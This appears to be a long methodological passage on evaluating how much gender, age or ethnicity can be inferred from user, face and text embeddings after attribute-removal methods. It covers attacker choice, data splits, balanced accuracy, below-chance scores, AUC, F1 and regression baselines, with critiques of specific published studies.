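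If the original vectors were normally distributed with the same covariance in both groups, then after this shrinking an attacker that uses only a vector's distance from the centre would reach a balanced accuracy of about 99% with 16 coordinates, while a linear attacker would reach only about 60%. This would explain the table, provided that the removal ran on all users rather than on equal numbers of men and women. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Training probably stopped before the end point, where s is about 0.00000003, but the women's vectors shrink faster before that point too.

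The underlying fault is that U2U-R measures absolute distance. Dividing every vector by 100 divides the distance term by 10,000 but doesn't change how well the best possible attacker performs.

A control with random labels would show whether a removal method adds label information to the vectors. The control assigns each user a random label, runs the removal on these labels instead of gender, and trains an attacker to predict them. The original vectors contain no information about the random labels, so if the attacker predicts them better than chance for users it was not trained on, the removal must have added that information.

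Adversarial training can have the same problem as U2U-R. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a recommender against an adversary on data from 130,046 music listeners. A new attacker's balanced accuracy on gender rose from 71.6% without the adversary to 98.2% with it. The reversed gradient in adversarial training also depends on each user's label, so it can push men and women in different directions. This may also explain the jump in leakage that Resheff and colleagues saw at length 50 and λ = 1.

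Including the attacker's test users in the removal can also push scores below chance. If a method makes the average vectors of men and women exactly equal over all users, any difference left among the attacker's training users must be reversed among its test users, so the attacker learns the wrong direction. This may be why a support vector machine scored only 41.0% on gender after Feng and colleagues applied RAID, their method for aligning the groups' distributions. Reversing the attacker's predictions would work on users included in the removal, but not necessarily on people who join later.

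### Why the training adversary's score is no evidence

An attribute can remain in a representation even if the adversary fails to predict it during training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early and clear demonstration of this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a neural network to turn a tweet into a vector and predict from it whether the tweet was positive or negative. The sensitive attribute was the author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and wording. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

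When nothing was done to remove race from the vectors, an attacker recovered it with 64.5% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary during training. Its accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, which reached 56.0%. New attackers did similarly on the other pairs of task and attribute they tried, reaching 57.3% to 63.1%.

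The attacker's only advantage was its timing, not its size or data. During training, the encoder changes the vectors after every step to weaken the adversary's current rule as much as possible, so the adversary is always learning from vectors that are about to change. An attacker trained afterwards learns from fixed vectors and can continue until it stops improving.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a stronger reversed gradient and several adversaries at once. Each reduced leakage somewhat, but none removed it completely. When they tested the attacker on 166,000 tweets left out of the adversarial training, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, which shows that race was better hidden in the tweets the encoder was trained on. Removal methods therefore need testing on people outside the training data as well as those in it.

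Öztürk and colleagues found a larger gap in face recognition. In one variant of their method, the adversary's balanced accuracy on gender was at most 51.8% at four removal strengths, while a new neural network reached at least 62.2% on the same models. In this variant, the adversary received a randomly perturbed version of each vector, but the system stored the unperturbed vector. An adversary attached to MultVAE's random draws could likewise fail to detect information in the means.

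### Linear, non-linear and local attackers

On untreated vectors the type of attacker often matters little. Feng and colleagues ran twelve attackers on user vectors from MovieLens-1M, before and after three kinds of removal. The post-training method in their comparison is the one from Li and colleagues. The table shows balanced accuracy on gender, in per cent, for six of the twelve:

| Attacker | Original vectors | Adversarial training | Post-training removal | RAID |
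|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 74.9 | 51.7 | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| Neural network, three layers | 74.5 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Support vector machine | 75.0 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| k nearest neighbours | 69.8 | 59.8 | 50.1 | 42.9 |
| Random forest | 69.5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 71.2 | 57.1 | 55.0 | 53.5 |

On the original vectors, the linear classifier scores within half a point of the best of the twelve attackers. After adversarial training it is almost at chance, but a three-layer network still reaches 64.2%. A researcher who picked an attacker for its results on the original vectors and used no other could conclude that adversarial training had worked. Feng and colleagues consider neural networks generally the strongest attackers. This holds in the first two columns, but boosted trees score highest in the last two.

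A k-nearest-neighbours attacker classifies a new vector by taking a vote among the labelled vectors closest to it. It can therefore detect a different kind of information from attackers that look for a boundary between groups. When Feng and colleagues used it to predict which of three age groups a user belonged to, its balanced accuracy rose from 50.9% on the original vectors to 69.4% after adversarial training.

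Öztürk and colleagues build this variety into their protocol. They train four families of attacker on every set of vectors: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, k nearest neighbours with 1, 11 or 51 neighbours, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The leakage they report is the highest balanced accuracy that any of these achieves. For gender alone, each of the four families comes first in at least one version of their experiments:

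| Version of the method | Strongest attacker | Its score | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Neural network | 51.7 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Without the term that preserves similarity between images of one person | Logistic regression | 53.2 | 51.1 | 53.2 |
| Simplified, with a non-linear encoder | k nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Reduced to 42 dimensions, no removal | Support vector machine | 70.7 | 68.2 | 53.9 |

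In the third row, the results for both the neural network and logistic regression suggest that the gender information has been removed. But k nearest neighbours still predicted gender correctly 64.3% of the time, even though the vectors had become nearly useless for recognising people. The last row shows that logistic regression can be near chance on gender even when nobody has tried to remove it.

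The type of attacker matters most when the removal method targets a particular type. LEACE, which makes the groups' average vectors equal, protects only against linear classifiers. After Öztürk and colleagues applied it, logistic regression's balanced accuracy on gender dropped from 65.1% to 48.0%, while the neural network's went from 95.8% to 96.0%.

### Scaling and tuning

Most attackers other than decision trees are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. The usual fix is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the attacker's training users. Any real attacker can do this, so leaving it out only weakens the test. When Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network on vectors crowded around one direction, without rescaling them or correcting for unequal class sizes, the network assigned every image to the majority class. They now rescale the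 inputs and weight the classes for every attacker trained by gradient descent.

Tuning can also favour the defence, because researchers usually try many settings of a removal method and keep the one with the best results. If they judge each setting by one fixed attacker, they may select a setting that happens to suit that attacker's weaknesses. They should tune the attacker just as carefully, choosing its size, penalty and training time on labelled users kept apart from both its training and its test users, and repeat this for each set of vectors. Öztürk and colleagues mostly used fixed attacker settings, but as a check they added a neural network selected on people held out for that purpose. This and other checks, such as training attackers on the test datasets, raised the measured leakage by at most 3.5 points for the vectors with near-chance leakage that still worked well for recognising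 people.

### How many labelled users the attacker has

Published studies give their attackers data on very different shares of users. Li and colleagues report using 10%, and Feng and colleagues use 80%. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a study of recommenders trained across users' own devices, uses 20%, assuming that some users cooperate with the attacker or have disclosed their attributes. Li and colleagues say they tested on the remaining 90% of users, but this is doubtful because the scores that match 57 of 80 and 71 of 91 imply a test on only 171 people from MovieLens-1M.

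Feng and colleagues measured how much the share matters by varying it for a neural network on MovieLens-1M. The figures are balanced accuracy on gender, in per cent:

| Share of users with known gender | Original vectors | Adversarial training | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.9 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 59.6 | 51.5 |
| 60% | 75.2 | 60.4 | 52.5 |
| 80% | 75.7 | 62.4 | 53.3 |

On the original vectors, an attacker trained on 20% of users already achieves most of the score it reaches with 80%, and the gain from 60% to 80% is small. Feng and colleagues conclude that their method is insensitive to the share of users available to the attacker. The attacker's scores against their method are low at every share, but they rise at each step and have not levelled off at 80%, so a larger labelled population might reveal more. A removal method tested with 20% of users can also look better than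 one tested with 80% simply because its attacker had less data, so a fair comparison requires the same attackers and the same data for each method.

The source of the labelled vectors can matter more than their number. Öztürk and colleagues trained their main attackers on one large collection of face images and tested them on people from other collections, which is a demanding test because photographs in different collections differ in quality and style. When they instead trained attackers on half the people in a test collection and attacked the other half, ethnicity leakage for one setting of their method rose from 36.2% to 53.4% (chance is 25%). They therefore claim near-chance ethnicity leakage only for attackers trained on the original collection.

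### Splitting by person

The attacker's training and test sets must contain different people, not just different records. If a dataset has ten photographs of each person and the researcher splits the photographs at random, the training set will contain other photographs of the same person, labelled with their gender, for almost every test photograph. The attacker can find the closest match and copy its label, even if the vectors contain no general information about gender. The score then measures how well the vectors identify people.

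Öztürk and colleagues excluded 4 people from one test collection and 552 from another because their names also appeared in the training collection.

Elazar and Goldberg's results on gender and age may have this problem. Their data come from 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each, and the paper describes the split in terms of tweets, with 160,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. If the same users were in both sets, an attacker could have learned to recognise a user's favourite topics and recalled that user's gender. The results on race are less likely to be affected, because that corpus covers 2.8 million users.

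When a recommender dataset has one vector per user, splitting the vectors into training and test sets also splits the users, so no one appears in both. The same person can appear in both sets if a company stores a vector per session or per month, or if one person has several accounts. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) goes further by training the recommender on one group of users and testing it on another. This also shows whether a removal method works on users it was not trained on, the question Elazar and Goldberg raised with unseen tweets.

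### Is a very strong attacker realistic?

One objection is that this standard is too strict. An attacker needs vectors from the same system, labelled with known attributes, and few outsiders have these for 80% of a company's users. Li and colleagues call an attacker trained on the full dataset "too strong and impractical". On this view, a removal method protects people if it defeats every attacker likely to exist, even if a better-equipped laboratory could still recover the attributes.

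The objection is partly valid for attackers with unlimited data, but it mostly doesn't apply to the failures described so far. The attacker that predicted gender from the U2U-R vectors was free software with its default settings, and the one that beat Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was a copy of that adversary. Labels are not always scarce either. A business that buys user vectors may already know the age and gender of many of its customers, and the company that made the vectors may know them for millions of users.

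Attackers also adapt to the defence. One method that Öztürk and colleagues tested, PE-MIU, cuts each face vector into blocks and stores them in random order. Standard attackers do fairly badly on the shuffled vectors. But with blocks of 32 numbers or more, an attacker that first works out the original order brings leakage to within 11 points of its unprotected level. The company cannot take back vectors that someone has copied, so that person can wait for such an attack to appear.

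The right choice of attacker depends on why leakage is being measured. To estimate the risk from a particular outsider, it makes sense to give the attacker the same resources as that outsider, including a small number of labels. A claim that the vectors no longer contain gender requires testing with the strongest attackers available, because it covers all attackers. Strong attackers are also needed when the concern is unfair treatment. A lender's model trained on millions of repayment records will use any pattern in the vectors that helps its predictions, including one that separates men from women, even if it was not trained to infer gender. In each case, the claim should include the attackers' type, training data and number of labels.

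### Leakage outside the vector

An attacker may see only a system's recommendations, not its user vectors. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* predicts attributes from lists of 20 recommendations, keeping the lists the same while varying what else the attacker knows. On MovieLens-1M, a neural network that saw only which films were on the list predicted gender with an accuracy of 68.0% to 71.0%, depending on how many users had disclosed their gender. That is no better than always answering "male". The same type of network reached 73.8% when it also had the recommender's film vectors, and 76.4% when the attacker used other users' viewing histories to build an imitation of the recommender. For occupation, which has 21 categories, accuracy rose from 12.8% with the lists alone to 21.4% when the attacker knew more.

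Vassøy and colleagues examined whether a low score on the vectors predicts a low score on the lists. They compared several recommenders, with and without attribute removal, on MovieLens-1M and on artificial data. One of their attackers on the lists was a neural network that read the top 40 recommendations in order. The other calculated the share of each listed film's viewers who belonged to the smaller group, and used the median share as its score. Removing gender or age from the vectors made the lists of different groups more alike, but the vector score poorly predicted which of two models had the more neutral lists.

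Differences in attacker strength may explain part of this mismatch. Vassøy and colleagues attacked the vectors of their main models with logistic regression, a linear method that can miss much of the attribute information remaining after adversarial training. A model could then show little leakage in its vectors and a lot in its lists, even though the information in the lists came from the vectors.

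Recommendation lists can also reveal information that the vectors do not contain, because most recommenders, including those in this study, leave out films the user has already seen. If removal made every user's vector identical, the system would rank all films the same way for everyone but still delete the films each person had watched. If a very popular film is missing from the top of someone's list, they have probably seen it, and viewing histories predict gender. The rule that a list reveals no more than the vector therefore holds only for lists computed from the vector alone.

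Removing an attribute from the vectors can even create a new way for it to leak. In the system studied by Li, Fang and colleagues, each user's device trains the adversary locally and sends the resulting gradients to a central server. Those gradients depend on the user's true gender, because the adversary is learning to predict it. With an ordinary adversary, a server that analysed the gradients could infer gender with up to 90% accuracy, regardless of what the vectors revealed. Adding random noise inside the adversary lowered this to 58% for the same recommender, but more noise also made the adversary worse at removing gender from the vectors.

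## Balanced accuracy for gender and other categories

An attacker that predicts gender gives one answer per test user. A confusion matrix sorts these answers by counting how many members of each class the attacker put into each class. For the attacker that Ganhör and colleagues trained on MultVAE's vectors, two published scores are enough to reconstruct the matrix. The attacker was right for 69.2% of all users and had a balanced accuracy of 70.7%, and only one pair of success rates for men and women fits both numbers. Scaled to all 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, the matrix is approximately:

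| | Attacker answers "man" | Attacker answers "woman" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,331 men | 2,913 | 1,418 | 67.3% |
| 1,709 women | 442 | 1,267 | 74.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the last column, (67.3% + 74.1%)/2 = 70.7%. Plain accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of users, (2,913 + 1,267)/6,040 = 69.2%.

A program that answers "man" for everyone has a plain accuracy of 71.7%, which is higher than the attacker's. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, clearly below the attacker's, because it is right for all of the men and none of the women. Judged by plain accuracy, the vectors would therefore look safe. Plain accuracy weights each class by its size, so an attacker that uses real information about gender can lose accuracy by classifying more women but fewer men correctly.

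The chance level of balanced accuracy does not depend on class sizes. An attacker that ignores the vector predicts "woman" with the same probability q for women and men. It is then right for a share q of the women and 1 − q of the men, which average to 50% for any q. With k classes, the probabilities of the k answers add up to 1, so the average is 1/k, or 33.3% for three age groups and 4.8% for 21 occupations. To compare attributes with different numbers of classes, one can rescale the score to (BAcc − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect attacker. For two classes this is 2·BAcc − 1.

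Balanced accuracy does not measure how likely a single prediction is to be correct. Of the 2,685 users whom the attacker classifies as women, only 47% are women, because there are many more men to misclassify. The prediction is still informative, since women make up only 28% of all users.

### Removing gender from MultVAE

Ganhör and colleagues added a training adversary to MultVAE, called the result Adv-MultVAE, and attacked both models on films and on music. The music data come from 15,557 men and 4,415 women. All figures except the last column are percentages:

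| Data and model | Accuracy | Always "man" | Balanced accuracy | 2·BAcc − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, MultVAE | 69.2 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 0.41 |
| MovieLens-1M, Adv-MultVAE | 56.5 | 71.7 | 57.2 | 0.14 |
| Music, MultVAE | 70.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 0.43 |
| Music, Adv-MultVAE | 63.1 | 77.9 | 60.9 | 0.22 |

The removal cut this attacker's advantage by about two thirds on films and half on music. Plain accuracy would not have been useful for judging this reduction, because it is below the always-"man" baseline in every row, even for the unprotected model.

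The comparison slightly overstates the adversary's effect, because the unprotected model comes from the stage of training with the best recommendations, whereas Adv-MultVAE mostly comes from the last few steps. On MovieLens-1M, the attacker's score fell from 70.7% to 57.2%, but an attacker on the unprotected model's final stage scored 69.3%, so 1.4 points of the fall would have occurred without an adversary. The comparison also overstates the loss of recommendation quality. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, quality fell from 0.621 to 0.593, but the unprotected model's final stage also scored 0.591.

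Choosing the stage for Adv-MultVAE by the training adversary's balanced accuracy is a weaker point in the design. The adversary misses gender information that a separate attacker finds, so the stage where it did worst may not be the one with the least leakage. Training a new attacker at several stages and testing it on users set aside for tuning would take more computation, but it would measure how much gender information a separate attacker can recover.

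### Attackers that mostly answer with the largest class

Standard training weights every user equally, so when classes are unequal in size, an attacker learns to favour the larger class. Evaluating the attacker with balanced accuracy does not correct this bias, so it may score poorly.

Take again a single normally distributed number per user, with the means of men and women d standard deviations apart, and suppose that 71.7% of users are men. The halfway threshold still gives the highest balanced accuracy. For the highest plain accuracy, the attacker should answer "woman" only where women's density is more than 2.5 times men's, which moves the threshold far towards the women:

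| d | Threshold | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halfway | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | Best for plain accuracy | 98.3% | 5.4% | 72.0% | 51.8% |
| 1.09 | Halfway | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 1.09 | Best for plain accuracy | 91.9% | 37.9% | 76.6% | 64.9% |

At d = 0.5, an attacker with perfect knowledge of both distributions would reach a balanced accuracy of only 51.8%, which a reader could easily mistake for successful removal. Moving the attacker's threshold would raise it to 59.9%. The gap between the two scores is largest when leakage is moderate or weak, which is the range removal methods aim for.

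Öztürk and colleagues found this effect in face recognition. They reduced face vectors to 42 dimensions, without trying to remove ethnicity, and predicted ethnicity by a vote among the 51 nearest labelled faces. Of the labelled faces, 77% belonged to the group they call Caucasian and 6% to the Asian group. If the vectors contained no information about ethnicity, a typical face would have about 39 Caucasian neighbours and 3 Asian ones. A face with 12 Asian neighbours, four times the expected number, would still not be classified as Asian. Dividing each group's votes by its share of the labelled faces corrects for this, and it raised balanced accuracy on the same vectors from 26.6% to 37.6%, where chance is 25%.

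The four groups in their test set were about equally large, so balancing the test data does not solve the problem. Their deep network without class weights or rescaled inputs also failed after a removal method had deleted 480 of the vectors' 512 coordinates. It assigned 96.1% of the test images to the Caucasian group and had a balanced accuracy of 27.3%, compared with 40.4% for their standard network.

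One can correct an attacker for unequal classes by giving errors on small classes more weight in training, moving the decision threshold using labelled users outside the test set, or repeating members of the smaller class until the classes are equal. Ganhör and colleagues repeated randomly chosen women in their training data, which may be why their attacker did better on women than on men. The repetition has to come after the split into training and test users, so that no one appears in both.

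### Scores below chance

A lower score is better only down to the chance level, although papers on attribute removal usually mark lower scores as better without qualification. With two classes, reversing an attacker's answers turns a balanced accuracy of 44% into 56%.

A below-chance attacker can also be improved when there are more than two classes, although there is no single opposite answer to switch to. If an attacker scores b, below chance, on k classes, we can replace each answer it gives with the other class whose members most often receive that answer. The new score is at least (1 − b)/(k − 1). For two classes this is the plain reversal, 1 − b. For three classes, an attacker that is always wrong becomes one that scores at least 50%, against a chance level of 33.3%. For 21 occupations, an attacker that is always wrong is only guaranteed to reach 5.0%, against a chance level of 4.8%,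 because ruling out one occupation leaves 20 others.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) report many such scores in their study of *LEGO*, a method for removing several attributes at once. LEGO makes one copy of the table of user vectors per attribute and edits each copy to reduce an estimate of the information it contains about that attribute. It then combines the copies in a weighted average. The attacker is a small neural network trained on 80% of users and tested on the rest, using five-fold cross-validation.

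In one comparison, using MultVAE on the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset, the reported balanced accuracy on gender is 49.3% after LEGO, the paper's own method, and 44.15% after AdvX, an adversarial method. The rule that lower is better therefore favors AdvX, even though LEGO's result is much closer to 50%, at 0.7 points away compared with 5.85.

When there are several attributes, Yu and colleagues report only the average score, so the chance level is also an average. For gender (two classes) and age (three), it is (50 + 33.3)/2 = 41.7%. Including occupation (21 classes) lowers it to (50 + 33.3 + 4.8)/3 = 29.4%. The table shows some of their results, in per cent, with these chance levels added. NCF is another recommender, and D2DFR is an earlier method that removes attributes one after another.

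| Vectors | Attributes | Chance | Before removal | D2DFR | LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | Gender | 50.0 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 49.1 |
| | Gender, age | 41.7 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 36.1 |
| | Gender, age, occupation | 29.4 | 41.8 | 35.0 | 28.2 |
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | Gender | 50.0 | 76.1 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| | Gender, age | 41.7 | 71.9 | 61.1 | 56.3 |
| | Gender, age, occupation | 29.4 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 41.6 |

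The 36.11% for gender and age on MovieLens-100K is 5.6 points below chance, with a standard deviation of only 0.84 points over ten runs. If age was at its chance level, the gender score must have been 38.9%, and reversing the attacker's gender answers would give 61.1%. If gender was at 50%, age must have been at 22.2%, and the relabelling above would raise that to at least 38.9%. In both cases the attacker's answers contain information about the test users.

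Yu and colleagues summarise each method by its average percentage reduction in balanced accuracy, which is 24.31% for LEGO. A method scores better on this measure if it pushes balanced accuracy below chance. Bringing the 60.3% in the table down to chance would be a 31% reduction, but LEGO brings it down to 36.1%, which counts as 40%. The measure also makes results that are still well above chance look better than they are. On MovieLens-1M, LEGO's 56.3% for gender and age is a 22% reduction, but about half of the original excess over chance remains.

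Averages over attributes also hide which attribute leaks. Individual scores are available for a separate experiment with LightGCN on MovieLens-1M. Removing gender alone lowered the balanced accuracy for gender from 71.3% to 51.2%. Removing gender and occupation together left gender at 55.1% and occupation at 5.8%, so nearly all of the remaining leakage concerned gender.

Averaging over runs causes a similar problem. AdvX with LightGCN on MovieLens-100K has an average of 54.8% on gender, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, so the typical run is about 19 points above or below chance. Two runs at 36.5% and 73.1%, for example, would average 54.8% even though the vectors leak substantially in both. It is therefore better to compute the advantage for each run and then average. The decision to reverse an attacker's answers should depend on labelled users outside the test set, because choosing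 the better direction on the test users would make even random answers look like leakage.

Öztürk and colleagues treat a leakage score below chance as equal to chance. A method therefore gets no credit for pushing the score below chance, but the rule can miss leakage that an attacker could find by reversing the predictions.

### Why an attacker does worse than guessing

Some below-chance scores are random variation from a small test set. Others are systematic, usually because the training data depend on the labels of the test users.

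An attacker that learns nothing from the vectors, and so guesses the majority class of its training data, can have a balanced accuracy of 0% under leave-one-out evaluation. Suppose there are 50 men and 50 women, and the attacker predicts each person's gender after training on the other 99. When a woman is left out, the training data contain 50 men and 49 women, so the attacker guesses "man". When a man is left out, it guesses "woman", so every prediction is wrong.

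In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied this effect in realistic models. On random data, where a fair test gives an average AUC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a vote among the five nearest neighbours both averaged 0.48, because their predictions follow the training average less closely. A dummy model that predicts the negative of the average training label had an AUC of 1. The bias shrinks as more people are held out at once, but the dummy model still averaged 0.55 when 100 out of 250 to 300 people were held out.

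The bias disappears if every training set has the same share of each class. Austin and colleagues achieve this by also dropping one random training example of the opposite class each time. On 49 public datasets, this raised logistic regression's median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. The bias matters most for leakage studies with few people, such as those on gait or eye movements. With thousands of users and five parts of similar composition, it is probably too small to explain the scores for LEGO.

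Attribute removal can create a much stronger dependence between the training and test sets. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain scan analysis, shows that accuracy can fall below chance when researchers balance a feature over the full dataset but ignore the balancing when they split the data. The same problem arises when a removal method equalises the average vectors of men and women over all users, including test users. If the attacker's training set contains 80% of each gender and the test set contains 20%, any chance difference between the averages in the training set appears in the test set four times as large and in the opposite direction.

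Suppose the vectors have 32 independent, normally distributed coordinates that contain no gender information, and a removal method makes the average vectors for the two genders exactly equal. An attacker then assigns each test user to the gender with the nearer training average. The attacker's expected balanced accuracy is about 44% with the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, and about 34% with the same gender mix but only 943 users, the size of MovieLens-100K. Scores can therefore be well below chance even when the original vectors have no leakage.

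This may contribute to the results of Yu and colleagues. LEGO edits the full table of vectors using all users' labels, and they don't mention holding back any users for the attack. This effect is unlikely to fully explain the results, because LEGO reduces an estimate of information rather than equalising averages, and its score for gender alone on the same LightGCN vectors was 49.1%.

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports the same problem with a standard correction, which subtracts from the data whatever an unwanted variable predicts. Applying the correction before splitting the data led to below-chance accuracy, but repeating it within each train-and-test round of cross-validation removed the bias. A leakage study can likewise fit the removal on some users and train and test the attacker on others, provided the removal method yields a function that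 applies to new users. LEGO only edits existing vectors, so the control with random labels is more suitable. If the attacker falls below chance in that control too, the cause is the editing and not gender.

Scores below 50% can still be a privacy problem for the users in the table. In the example with 943 users, reversing the classifier's answers would give a score of about 66%, although the original vectors revealed nothing.

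On some datasets, many standard classifiers do worse than chance no matter how the data is split. This is called antilearning, and *The Same Analysis Approach* lists it as a separate cause of below-chance accuracy.

### What 55% can mean

A balanced accuracy of 55%, even when measured correctly, can result from very different patterns of leakage. In one case, every user's vector is shifted slightly towards their gender, and the attacker's score is normally distributed in both groups, with means a quarter of a standard deviation apart. In another, a tenth of users have histories that reveal their gender with certainty, and the other users' vectors contain no information about it. The attacker is right about that tenth and about half of the other users, so its balanced accuracy is again 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

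The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate distinguishes the two cases. It is the share of women the attacker correctly identifies when the threshold is high enough that it misclassifies very few men, say 1%, as women.

| | Slight tilt for everyone | Certainty about a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Women identified when 1% of men are misclassified | 1.9% | 11.0% |
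| Women identified when 0.1% of men are misclassified | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| Information about gender, with equal groups | 0.01 bits | 0.10 bits |

Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the 1% threshold selects 19 women and 10 men in the first column, so about a third of those selected are men. In the second column it selects 110 women and 10 men, and a stricter threshold selects 100 women and no men. Someone who wants to identify individuals would gain little from the slight tilt in the first column and a great deal from the vectors in the second. Balanced accuracy cannot show this difference, and AUC hardly shows it.

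Face recognition researchers already use this kind of measure for identification. Öztürk and colleagues report the share of same-person pairs a system accepts when it also accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. But they score their gender and ethnicity attackers by balanced accuracy, as the recommender studies do.

At low false-positive rates, the threshold depends on very few examples. On one of their test sets, 12 of 12,000 pairs determined the threshold for a rate of 0.1%, so they did not report a stricter one. A fifth of MovieLens-1M contains about 866 men, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about nine men, and 0.1% means less than one. The measure also has to be computed twice, once with women as the positive class and once with men, because a system may reveal the gender of some women with certainty but of no men.

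### AUC and F1

AUC is the probability that the attacker scores a random woman above a random man. It needs no threshold and does not depend on the ratio of men to women, so it is a useful check on an attacker that favours the larger class. In the earlier example with d = 0.5, moving the threshold changes balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 51.8%, but AUC stays at 0.64. A balanced accuracy near 50% with an AUC well above 0.5 suggests that the threshold is wrong. The check works only if AUC is computed from the attacker's scores, not its yes-or-no predictions.

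AUC measures the quality of a ranking and can miss information that the ranking does not use. In the earlier example of two groups with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, ranking users by the value gives an AUC of 0.5, while ranking them by distance from the mean gives 0.70. With more than two classes there is no single ranking, so Öztürk and colleagues compute an AUC for each class against all the others and average them.

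F1 is less suitable for measuring leakage. For one class, it combines the share of that class the attacker finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of members found, FP the number of outsiders wrongly included and FN the number of members missed. The attacker in the first table of this section has an F1 of 0.58 for women and 0.76 for men. The program that answers "man" for everyone has an F1 of 0 for women but 0.84 for men, which is higher than the attacker's. Answering "woman" for everyone gives an F1 of 0.44 for women. F1 therefore depends on which class is called positive and how common that class is, and it has no fixed chance level.

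Yu and colleagues report the micro-averaged F1, which sums the counts over all classes before applying the formula. When each user belongs to exactly one class, every wrong answer is one false positive for the class chosen and one false negative for the true class. The two totals are therefore equal, and the formula reduces to plain accuracy. Their F1 scores thus have the same weakness as plain accuracy when groups differ in size.

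The attacker is a standard network, and the paper mentions no class weights. If the user vectors contained no gender information, such a network should learn to always answer "man", which would be right for 71.7% of MovieLens-1M users. But after LEGO on NCF, the reported F1 is only 44.8%, and in most rows F1 is close to balanced accuracy. The attack probably used equal numbers of men and women, in which case the baseline for F1 is 50%.

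## Regression error for age

An attacker that predicts age as a number can be wrong by two years or by forty, and a regression score takes the size of the error into account. Write y for a user's true age, ŷ for the predicted age, ȳ for the mean age of the test users and N for their number. The three usual measures are:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/N) Σ|ŷ − y|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(ŷ − y)²]
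- R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(ȳ − y)²

MAE and RMSE are both in years, but RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them. R² is the fraction by which the attacker reduces squared error compared with predicting the mean age for everyone. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean and negative for predictions worse than that.

The best constant prediction of age is the median under MAE and the mean under RMSE. For example, five users aged 20, 22, 28, 30 and 70 have a median age of 28 and a mean of 34. Predicting 28 for all of them gives an MAE of 11.6 years and an RMSE of 19.3, while predicting 34 gives an MAE of 14.4 and an RMSE of 18.4. An attacker's MAE should therefore be compared with the MAE from predicting the median, and its RMSE with the RMSE from predicting the mean.

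R² includes a baseline, and its equivalent for absolute error is D², which is 1 minus the ratio of the attacker's MAE to the MAE of always predicting the median age. Scikit-learn's *d2_absolute_error_score* uses the median of the test users. A real attacker knows only the median of its training users, so even the best constant prediction available to it can score slightly below 0.

### An error in years needs a baseline

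de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, examined these measures in research that predicts people's age from brain scans. One of their datasets, UK Biobank, covers ages 45 to 82 with a standard deviation of 7.5 years. The other, Cam-CAN, covers ages 18 to 87 with a standard deviation of 18.4. If ages are roughly normally distributed, predicting the median for everyone gives an MAE of about 6 years in the first dataset and 15 in the second. An MAE of 6 years would mean that a model had learned nothing from the UK Biobank scans, but it would be an excellent result on Cam-CAN.

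Neither R² nor MAE is directly comparable between studies whose test sets cover different age ranges. De Lange and colleagues found that R² falls when the people tested are closer in age, because there is less variation to explain. MAE falls too, so a narrower age range makes a model look worse on R² but better on MAE. *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation* also warns that the age range of the test set distorts comparisons of MAE between studies.

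Leakage studies still report errors without a baseline. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) summarises earlier work on vectors computed from people's voices, in which a linear classifier predicted gender with over 99.8% accuracy and regressors predicted age with an MAE of about 4.9 years. The paper concludes that gender is the easiest attribute to predict and age the hardest. These two results cannot support that ranking, because an error of 4.9 years would be a third of the baseline error in a population with an age spread like Cam-CAN's and four fifths of it in one like UK Biobank's.

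### An error above the baseline is the attacker's fault

Any attacker can ignore the vector and predict the median age of its training users, which gives the baseline MAE. An attacker whose MAE is clearly above this baseline has done worse than it needed to, and the extra error is not additional privacy. A removal method that raises the MAE from 8 years to the baseline of 9.6 may have hidden age from this attacker, but a method that raises it to 11 has achieved nothing more.

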